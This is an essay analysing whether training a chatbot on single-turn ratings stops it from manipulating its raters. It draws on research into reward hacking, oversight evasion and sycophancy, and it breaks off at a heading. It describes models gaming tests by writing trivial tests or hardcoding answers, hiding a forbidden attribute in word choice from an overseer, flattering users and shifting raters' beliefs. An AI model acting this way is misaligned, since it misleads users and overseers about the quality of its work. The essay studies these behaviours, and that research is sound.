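# Influence on Human Judgment That Pays Off Within a Single Turn

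## Per-turn training and why it was proposed as a safeguard

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge replies and training makes similar replies more or less common. The method's weakness is that a chatbot can get better judgments either by writing better replies or by influencing the person judging them.

Researchers have worried for some years that a system could raise its ratings by influencing the person who gives them. Often the worry is about slow influence, where a system talks to the same person for months, makes that person easier to please, and collects higher ratings afterwards. One proposed safeguard is to train the system only on the rating of its current reply, so that later ratings don't affect what it learns to do now. This proposal is partly right, and which part is right depends on the details of the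 training.

### How ratings become behavior

Suppose a woman who is starting a company asks a chatbot whether her business plan is ready for investors. The plan's profit forecast leaves out the cost of finding customers, which is a serious flaw. In one possible reply, Reply A, the chatbot points out the missing cost and tells her that investors will notice it. In another, Reply B, it praises the plan and tells her she is ready.

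RLHF starts from a language model that can already write fluent replies, usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it on examples of good answers. Developers then sample two or more replies to the same question, such as A and B, and ask a rater which is better. The rater, whose judgment becomes the training signal, may be a paid annotator who has never met the founder, or the founder herself pressing a thumbs-up button. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes this feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous".

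Next, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, which takes a question *x* and a reply *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)* that predicts how well raters would like the reply. The fitting rests on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model: the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard form:

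$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. If reply B scores one point above reply A, B has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point gap raises that to 88%. Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores, so if raters choose B over A in 73 cases out of 100, the scores end up about one point apart. The formula doesn't capture why the raters chose B, and they may have found it more useful or liked hearing it.

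In the last stage, developers train the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the chatbot a little at a time. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers the probability of the others. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but the rater's role stays the same.

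### Turns, horizons and the myopic objective

A turn is one reply by the system, running from the person's message to the point where someone can rate the reply. The horizon is the number of turns whose rewards count when training decides how much credit a reply deserves. In ordinary reinforcement learning the horizon is long. The learner maximizes the present reward plus the rewards that follow, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

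$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Setting γ to zero removes every term after the first. This gives a myopic, or per-turn, objective with a horizon of one, which credits each reply only with its own rating.

A third reply to the founder, reply C, tells her that investors go by enthusiasm and hardly read forecasts. She finds this glib and gives it 2 out of 10, where reply A would have earned 6. But she comes to believe it and stops worrying about her numbers, and from then on she gives 9 to replies that she would once have given 6. Reply A leads 6 to 2 over one turn and 12 to 11 over two, but C leads 20 to 18 over three. The replies are the same in each case, so the number of ratings added up determines which one scores higher.

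Standard chatbot training, at least as researchers described it in 2024, optimizes over a short horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF generally optimizes the reward of the next response and ignores the rest of the conversation. A chatbot trained this way can hold a conversation of thirty turns, but it picks each reply as if it were the last.

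### The argument for myopia

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made the case with news recommenders in mind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Developers score such a system on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing the users, for instance by driving off readers who are hard to predict or narrowing the tastes of those who remain. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift.

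They proposed changing the learner instead of the score. They thought it was intractable to write a reward that correctly accounts for every possible way of affecting people, but a developer can choose a learning algorithm that does not respond to the benefit of such effects. They call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as though it were not there. They say myopia hides this one because the shift can improve only future performance, so "myopic learners have no incentives to cause distributional shift". This approach is attractive because the developer does not have to foresee the particular trick, and reply C is ruled out even if no one thought of it.

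Krueger and his co-authors point out that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident, and that it has no incentive to protect them either. They consider this second point an advantage, since people ought to be able to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that long horizons provide more opportunities for manipulation. Its example is a recommender, which can't addict a user in a single step but could do so gradually by optimizing over many. The 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues cites this work, alongside Krueger's, as an argument for keeping systems myopic. That reading is a little generous, because the 2023 paper doesn't say that short horizons remove every opportunity for manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suspect that clickbait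 and angry posts on social media spread in part because they pay off in one step. They also write that RLHF, without constraints, probably gives a system an incentive to win its raters' approval by any available means.

The most developed version of the argument comes from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training an agent only on the reward for its present step plus a human or AI overseer's estimate of how useful that step looks for the future. Any long-range planning the agent learns then comes from the overseer's foresight, not from the agent's own later success. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control present and future states and rewards, while their scheme gives it an incentive to control only the present ones, because later rewards do not appear in the objective.

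The researchers also tested myopic training on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model earned a reward in the first step if its tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then sloppy code that passed them. It scored well in training but badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. Under myopic training, with the same rewards, it scored lower in training but better on the held-back tests. The researchers had designed the environment so that cheating required both steps, and had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there was something to learn. The result therefore confirms the mechanism in a case built to show it, and is useful but limited evidence about products.

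### Influence that pays at once

Myopia removes the incentive for reply C because the payoff from C arrives two turns later. The incentive for reply B remains. If the founder enjoys the praise in B, or if it convinces her that the plan is sound, B itself gets the higher rating, which even the shortest training horizon includes.

Farquhar and his colleagues concede that their method cannot solve cases where a single undesired action earns a high reward. They give the example of sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise beyond what the facts support. They add that an agent trained with their method still has an incentive to manipulate whoever supplies the approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Their programming task also allows cheating within a single step, because in the second step the model can write code that recognizes the test cases and prints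 the expected answers.

A per-turn objective therefore removes only the incentive for influence that is rewarded after the turn ends. The protection this gives depends on how much influence can be rewarded within a single turn, and so on how long a turn is.

### How long is a turn?

A chatbot writes a reply as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each in light of those before it, and a long answer can contain thousands. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that the same RLHF run can be described in two ways. The objective is myopic if the unit is a conversation turn, but long-horizon if the unit is a token, because the model chooses every token in the reply before the rater gives a single rating. By then, the full reply may have influenced her judgment.

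Both descriptions are correct, and the second explains why "myopic" can mislead. The short horizon applies only between turns. Within a turn, training credits the opening sentence with a rating that arrives after the closing one, so it rewards influence that builds over several paragraphs. Reply B, for example, might open with a warm paragraph about the founder's experience that answers nothing she asked. The per-turn objective rewards that paragraph if it makes her more receptive to the thin assessment further down.

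The gap widens with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves by searching the web, opening files and running programs. In 2026, an agent may work for hours before anybody rates the result. Suppose the founder asks one to get her plan ready for investors. It spends an afternoon on competitors and the forecast, sometimes sending her a progress note or asking her to approve a choice, and she rates the work once, in the evening. By the definition above, that is one turn, and an objective that counts only the evening's rating has a horizon of one. Yet a cheerful progress note in the afternoon can raise that rating, and training will credit the note for the increase. Her approvals may also make her feel that the plan is partly her own work, and so make her less inclined to fault it.

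Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a step more narrowly, as ending whenever a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way the agent could act on. Each search result ends a step, and so does each answer from the founder. By this definition the afternoon contains hundreds of steps, and training on the evening's rating alone is ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning, with all the incentives that myopia is meant to remove. They advise developers to keep the step well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable harm in a single step, and to shrink it to the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately.

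Per-turn training requires someone to supply a reward at every step, and the agent loses good strategies that the overseer would not have recognized in advance. In a small grid world where the researchers could vary the horizon freely, longer horizons tended to bring both better performance and more cheating. Their experiments with language models had at most two steps, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours. The researchers do not recommend the method for present systems and think better monitoring should come first.

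### Objectives that only look myopic

A system may also choose one step at a time, with no lookahead in its code, and still optimize over a long horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender as its engineers described it in 2016. For each candidate video, a model predicted how long the user's whole session would last, and the system showed the videos with the highest predictions. Each choice was greedy, with a horizon of one. But the length of a session depends on which videos come later and what the user does with them, so the prediction covers those later steps too.

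The company then deploys the system, records how long sessions last under it, refits the predictions to the new data and again shows whatever scores highest. In reinforcement learning this loop is called policy iteration, and it is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges on the policy that a full long-horizon learner would have found. The paper concludes that the effective horizon of such a system is probably best thought of as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimizes.

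They note that good predictions of long-run quantities are hard to get, that users and content change between rounds, and that real platforms filter and reorder the list before anyone sees it. Nobody has measured how much these problems weaken the effect. For chatbots, the effect depends on what the reward measures. A thumbs-up pressed right after reply B carries little information about what the founder will do later. If the developer instead scored each reply by whether the founder came back the next day, and retrained on the results every month, the training would still be per-turn in form but would reward whatever brings people back.

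A similar leak appeared in the DeepMind experiments. In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model learned to encode the nationality in its choice of words under ordinary training, but not under myopic training. The researchers then replaced the first step's reward, which had been an overseer's judgment of the summary, with the result a frozen model got by finishing the task. The optimization was as myopic as before, but the model again encoded the nationality, this time in how favorable the summaries sounded.

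Selection among models can also undo myopia. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present round should therefore never cooperate, and simple myopic learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy was still fully myopic, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate, because the copies that happened to cooperate had collected the later points and avoided being replaced.

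Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed even without selection. With its discount set to zero, it still settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so its estimate for cooperating included points that earlier cooperation had earned.

The proposed fix was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefits of each one's investment. This worked in the toy tests, apart from some small populations in which cooperation persisted up to 20% of the time, but it did not work well in the simulated news recommender. These environments are tiny and none contains a chatbot, but their selection step has an everyday counterpart. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that the routine cycle of training, retraining and tuning may push recommenders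 toward long-term manipulation if manipulation raises profits, even when each model optimizes a short-term metric. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with more returning users is selecting in the same way, whatever horizon each version was trained on.

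## A rating given by someone the reply has already affected

A reply can raise its own rating within a single turn because the user reads it before rating it. By the time the founder rates the chatbot's reply to her plan, the reply may already have changed how she feels and what she believes.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues write θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. Let $\theta_t$ be the founder's state before she reads a reply *a*, and $\theta_{t+1}$ her state afterwards. The reply then has two possible ratings:

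$$R_{\theta_t}(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\theta_{t+1}}(a)$$

$R_{\theta_t}(a)$ is the rating she would give the reply if she could judge it in the state she was in when she asked her question. $R_{\theta_{t+1}}(a)$ is the rating she gives in her state after reading it. The two ratings are equal if reading the reply doesn't change her.

Carroll and his co-authors define the myopic objective with $R_{\theta_t}$, the rating a person would give as they were before reading the reply. Nobody can collect that rating directly, because people have to read a reply to rate it. A thumbs-up button records something closer to $R_{\theta_{t+1}}$, the rating of the person after reading. So an argument for myopia that relies on the formal definition may not apply to a system trained on thumbs-up ratings.

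### Bob before and after

Carroll and his co-authors illustrate influence with a man named Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he values being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. If Bob rates each action by the values he held just before it, converting him earns a higher total rating than leaving him alone only over three turns or more, so a system that optimizes for a single turn leaves him alone.

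The horizon is still one, but Bob now rates the action after the system has taken it. If the system did nothing, he is still his natural self and rates that 10. If it showed him conspiracy theories, he has become a conspiracy theorist by then and rates that action 100.

| What the system does | Bob's rating as he was before | Bob's rating as he is after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 | 10 |
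| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Bob's preferences and the system's horizon are the same in both columns. Changing only when the rating is given turns a loss of 110 points into a gain of 90. Carroll and colleagues call an objective "final reward" if the person does all the rating from their last state, and they note that manipulating Bob is optimal under it even with a horizon of one.

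The comparison treats a 100 from the converted Bob and a 10 from the natural Bob as points on the same scale. The paper acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether the evaluations of a person's different selves can be compared this way. But a training process that uses scores from users makes the comparison anyway, because it receives only the numbers, with no record of which Bob gave them.

### Why standard RLHF resembles the later rater

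Carroll and his co-authors say that standard RLHF for language models may be viewed as similar to final reward, because developers ask people to compare replies retrospectively. Like the 2023 paper on manipulation, they warn that unconstrained training may teach a model to win over its raters through "flattery, authoritativeness, or hiding information". The same table also lists standard RLHF under myopic reward, which concerns how many turns count, while final reward concerns who does the rating. They acknowledge that matching RLHF to either objective depends on simplifications.

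One of those simplifications concerns comparisons. An annotator who compares replies A and B reads both before choosing, so both have affected her by then. Once she has learned from reply A about the missing cost of finding customers, B's assurance that the plan is ready will probably move her less. A founder who sees only reply B doesn't get that correction. An annotator may not get it either, because developers often draw both replies from the same chatbot. If that chatbot tends to praise, both replies may omit the cost.

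The later rating is sometimes the better one. The usual argument for retrospective ratings is that people refine their views over time, and a second example in the paper supports it. A user of a recommender enjoys clickbait at first but becomes disillusioned after getting it. With a horizon of one, clickbait gets the higher rating if the user judges by their original views, but ordinary news does if they judge after becoming disillusioned.

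A third example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge −100 while tired and 100 once energized. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would accept what happens to Diana, though the two cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and his co-authors conclude that the structure of the problem may not be enough to settle whose rating should count. Reply A raises the same difficulty because it also changes the founder. She learns that her forecast has a gap, and she may value the reply more as a result.

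### Exploiting a bias and shifting the rater

Reply B can get the founder's high rating in two ways. It can exploit a bias by appealing to a tendency she already has, without changing her. Or it can shift the rater by changing her beliefs, mood or standards before she rates.

Suppose reply B deserves 4 out of 10 on substance because it says almost nothing about the founder's forecast. She likes praise, so with the views she held before reading it, she would give it 7. But reading it also convinces her that the plan is ready, which makes the reply seem accurate as well as kind, and she gives it 9. Three of the five extra points come from her existing bias, and the other two come from the reply changing her view of the plan. If reply A earns 6, the bias alone is enough for B to win.

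Praise can raise a rating with or without changing the rater. If the founder counts warmth as a merit in a reply, nothing about her has changed. If the praise puts her in a good mood and the mood makes her generous, θ has changed, since it includes emotions. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by having her rate an unrelated reply straight afterwards, because only the good mood would raise that rating too.

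Shifting the rater can also change a rating by more than exploiting a bias can. Exploiting a bias raises a rating only as much as that rater's bias allows, while shifting the rater can reverse it, as with Bob, who moves from −100 to 100 on the same content. But a bias is easier to find. If many raters share a taste for praise, it appears in thousands of comparisons, and a reward model can learn it without the chatbot having changed anybody's mind.

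### A diagram with one decision

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction in a different way, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. The nodes include the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize.

One of their diagrams shows a system that recommends posts to get clicks. It chooses the posts using a model of the user, which is based on the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Although the system makes only one decision, it can still gain by changing the user, because the change happens between the decision and the clicks. Everitt and his co-authors suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might get more of them by choosing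 posts that stir strong emotions.

They define an instrumental control incentive to describe this. Imagine that the agent could choose how its decision affects one variable *X*, separately from everything else the decision does. If that choice would matter to its utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. Formally, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

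$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here *U* is the utility the agent gets by acting optimally, and $U_{X_d}$ is what it would get if it acted the same way but *X* took the value it would have had under *d*. The expectations also take into account what the agent observes before deciding.

In the founder's case, the chatbot's best reply is B, which earns 9. If she rated the same reply B with the opinions she would have held after reading reply A, she would know about the missing cost and give it perhaps 3. Because changing her opinions changes the rating, the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on them. If she had rated on warmth alone, the swap would not have changed the rating and there would be no such incentive, even though B would still have earned the higher rating.

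In the diagram, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not, because no post can change what the user thought before seeing it. The original opinions do have what Everitt and his co-authors call value of control, meaning that the system would gain from setting them if it could.

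The system can respond to the user's original opinions. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy depends on it. Exploiting a bias fits this description, since the system learns what the user is like and acts on it, but so does ordinary good service. A recommender that shows chess videos to a chess player responds to the user's original opinions in the same way as one that shows gambling advertisements to a compulsive gambler. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases, so it can't distinguish a taste from a weakness.

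A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help in comparing the strength of incentives. We would need experiments to find out how much a chatbot gains by changing its reader.

### Is exploiting a bias only bad measurement?

One could object that exploiting a fixed bias doesn't belong in a discussion of influence. The founder liked praise before reading reply B and likes it just as much afterwards. On this view, her rating is like a kitchen scale that always reads fifty grams heavy, and the answer is to correct for the error. The objection would be that calling this manipulation confuses an old measurement problem with a new one about changing people.

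The objection is right that her state has not changed and that there is no instrumental control incentive on her opinions. This distinction also matters for the choice of remedy, since correcting for a known taste for praise would do nothing about a reader whom the reply has convinced. But the objection doesn't support the case for myopia, since exploiting a fixed bias is rewarded within the turn.

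It is also hard to separate the bias from the shift. A developer would have to know what the founder would say with no bias at all, and Carroll and colleagues argue that nobody can get at such a "true reward function" in practice. They consider the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores, clearly wrong as an account of human judgment, and they cite earlier results showing that learning people's biases from their behavior is impossible in general. The developer sees only the 9, which could be a 4 with five points of bias, or a 4 with three points of bias and two of persuasion.

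A reply that gets a high rating by exploiting a bias can also change what the reader believes and does. Suppose the founder rates reply B highly only because she enjoys praise. The reply may also convince her that her plan is ready, and she may send it to investors the next morning. Her new belief did not affect her rating, so training did not reward the chatbot for causing it. But training did make replies like B more common, and those replies can have the same side effect.

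### Influence as a side effect

Researchers disagree about whether an unrewarded change of this kind should count as the result of an incentive. Everitt and his co-authors exclude side effects. In their account, there is no instrumental control incentive on a variable that has no effect on the utility, even if every optimal policy affects that variable in a particular way.

Carroll and his co-authors chose a broader definition. They compare how a person's cognitive state develops under a policy with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. If the two differ under every optimal policy, they say the objective creates an incentive for influence, whether or not the change is what earned the reward. Their example is an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The system gains nothing from changing anyone, but its random behavior may still reliably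 change people. The narrow definition treats this as an accident, while the broad one counts it as an influence incentive because the more successfully developers optimize the objective, the more surely the change will occur.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the conversation begins, and he rates each action from the state he was in before it. A system with a horizon of one will show him more conspiracy theories, which earns 100 points instead of −100. His state after the turn doesn't affect the rating, so the system has no instrumental control incentive to keep him converted. However, he would have returned to his natural state if left alone, and every optimal reply prevents that. The objective therefore creates an incentive to influence him under the broad definition.

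The difference matters in practice because the person who rates a reply is often not the person who uses the chatbot. When a paid annotator supplies the training signal, the founder who later uses the chatbot has no effect on its reward. Under the narrow definition, there can be an incentive to shift the annotator's beliefs but not the founder's. If the habits that earned high ratings from annotators also mislead founders, the founders' false beliefs are side effects in the narrow sense, even though the founders are the ones harmed.

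The usual defence of the narrow definition is that accidental side effects tend to do less harm than changes a system gains from. Carroll and his co-authors note that a 2022 paper by Farquhar and others made this assumption precise under the name "stability", but that the paper's simulated recommender did not appear to meet the condition. For this reason, they call their own definition more conservative.

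The broad definition also has drawbacks. It needs a baseline in which the system does nothing, and Carroll and his co-authors concede that such a baseline is hard to specify in practice. For a chatbot, doing nothing might mean silence, a refusal or a bland answer, and each would leave the founder in a different state. The definition also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so Reply A counts as influence even though it tells the founder the truth about her forecast. Even so, the broad definition is better for judging whether per-turn training protects people, because a founder who has sent a flawed plan to investors is just as badly off if the chatbot earned no reward from her mistake.

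### How far one message moves an opinion

Whether shifting the rater matters in practice depends partly on how much a single reply can change a person before they rate it. The best evidence comes from experiments on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants reported how far they agreed with a political statement, and the researchers measured persuasion as the percentage-point difference in agreement between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

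Most participants had a conversation with a model, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Others read a single 200-word persuasive message. With GPT-4o, the conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than the message, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the message moved opinion by about seven points and the conversation by a little over ten. So a system limited to one reply keeps roughly two-thirds of the persuasive effect, even though it can't learn how the reader responds.

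The researchers gave some models the participant's initial attitude and reasons, and gave others details such as age and party affiliation as well. On average, this information raised persuasion by less than half a point. These results suggest that a message can shift a stranger's attitude almost as much as one written with knowledge of the person, although long-term influence is often thought to depend on a system learning about someone over months.

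They also ran a test that closely resembles per-turn selection. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, then generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about six points to about nine. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. The selected replies were somewhat less accurate, and among the open-source models the share of accurate claims was 2.2 points lower. Choosing one reply at a time therefore increased influence, although the replies were scored on belief change and not on the approval that RLHF collects.

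The effects fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for a median of ten months. Among those they could reach again, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decay is reassuring about long-term harm, but it doesn't help with ratings, because users who rate a reply right after reading it probably do so when its effect on them is near its strongest. The model is then trained on a judgment that the same person might no longer make a month later.

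Every participant in the 2026 experiments had a conversation of two to ten turns, so the experiments did not measure the effect of a single reply. In the first study, the AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, and averaged 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it lost 4.2 points, only matched debaters who had trained against it, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. If the volume of claims drives persuasion, as the researchers believe, a single long answer could shift its reader more than a short one.

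### From opinions to ratings

Those figures measure opinions on policy, but a chatbot's training depends on opinions of its replies. The 2026 study comes closest to connecting the two, because participants also rated their conversation partner afterwards. When the AI was held to human length and speed, its ratings fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale for both strength of argument and how much people felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. So the longer, faster replies that moved opinions further also earned higher ratings. This could be harmless, since a partner who offers more information may deserve a better rating.

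In the same study, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The ratings people gave just after a persuasive conversation barely reflected whether its claims were accurate.

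In the last of the four studies, the AI competed with professional fundraisers to win donations to Save the Children. It raised more money, and participants rated it higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the higher ratings "may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced". If so, this is a case of shifting the rater, in which people who have been persuaded also think better of whoever persuaded them. But participants could equally have been easier to persuade because they liked their partner.

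An AI's effect on people's opinions may not predict its effect on their ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But across conditions, the AI's effect on support for a petition was uncorrelated with its effect on signing. Pressing a rating button is also an action, so we can't infer how much a 200-word message would raise its own rating from the seven points it adds to agreement with a policy.

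Researchers in all these experiments also instructed the models to persuade, whereas a chatbot answering a founder's question usually has no such instructions. The participants were paid volunteers, and the issues were political ones on which many people have weakly held opinions. A founder may hold firmer views about her own company, or she may be easier to persuade because she badly wants to hear that it is ready. To find out, researchers would need to record people's opinions before and after a single reply, ask them to rate that reply, and compare their ratings with those of similar people whose opinions had not changed. None of these experiments did so.

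## Agreement and praise

Researchers told the models in the persuasion experiments to persuade, but chatbots can agree with people and praise them without being told to. Reply B, which assures the founder that her plan is ready for investors, is an ordinary kind of answer, and a fair amount of evidence now shows how often chatbots give such answers and how people rate them.

### Five assistants in 2023

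In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the assistants GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Developers have since replaced all five, so the figures are out of date, but later researchers still reuse the tests.

One test resembles the founder's situation. Assistants commented on a math solution, an argument or a poem, then commented again on the same text after the user had added a sentence such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this". GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive. The assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it or had written it, and criticized it more when the user said they disliked it.

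In another test, users told the assistants that their answers to factual questions didn't seem right. The assistants often apologized for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When users instead hinted at a wrong answer from the start, while saying they weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The last test used 15 famous poems that the assistants could credit to the right poet when asked. If the user named the wrong poet, the assistants often analyzed the poem under that name without mentioning the error.

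Only the test in which the user challenges the model's answer needs more than one exchange. The other three use one message and one reply, so the agreement appears in the same turn that a rater would judge. But this doesn't show that ratings caused the agreement. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some of it comes from the text a model first learns from and the example answers developers add afterwards.

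### What raters chose

To see whether raters had rewarded agreement, they turned to a public Anthropic dataset called HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers compared pairs of replies. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs on 23 features, for example which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the worker's choice from the labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

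Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature *i*, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature mattered to raters. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference between the two scores split into interpretable parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

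Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply a rater chose, although its rank varied with the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a reply with one such advantage would win at most about 56 of 100 comparisons against an otherwise equal reply, a gap of about a quarter of a point in Bradley-Terry scores. Reply B would gain a slight advantage from agreeing with the founder, and reply A would gain one from being true.

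A second experiment put truth and agreement in conflict. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the mistake. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison was between a polished argument and a one-line denial. The agreeing reply usually scored below the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

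Crowd workers without internet access also compared the explained correction with the agreeing reply, with five workers judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing reply wasn't flattering them. Some of those who chose it may have already believed the misconception, and others may have come to believe it while reading, which would mean the reply changed their judgment within a single turn. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody asked the workers what they believed beforehand.

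Two forms of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating a user's mistake about a poet, increased as Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning against such a reward model. But when the researchers picked the replies from an earlier model that the reward model scored highest, those replies repeated users' mistakes less often, presumably because the reward model also gave higher scores to accurate replies.

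### Later work on the same question

Agreeing with someone is often correct. A founder who says that investors will ask about costs is right, and confirming it isn't sycophantic. The 2023 analysis counted any match with the user's views, whether or not they were sound. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), separated agreement with sound views from agreement with unsound ones.

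The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and kept those in which the user makes a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. On a test set of 99 examples, the model agreed with human experts 92.9% of the time. The main measure is the share of reply pairs in which the rater preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which the rater preferred the less agreeable one.

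| Dataset | Who rates | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, asked to judge as if the request were theirs | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, recruited to study differing values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

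*Difference in percentage points; a positive number means that raters leaned toward the more agreeable reply.*

Raters had a weak preference for agreement, and ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of the preference also appeared in cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like being agreed with.

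The audit weakens the case that models learn excessive agreement from human ratings, but does not rule it out. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favored the agreeable reply most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement was least deserved. The researchers also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. They did not train a model on the ratings, so it is unknown how much of this preference a model would learn.

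### Two reasons to favor agreement

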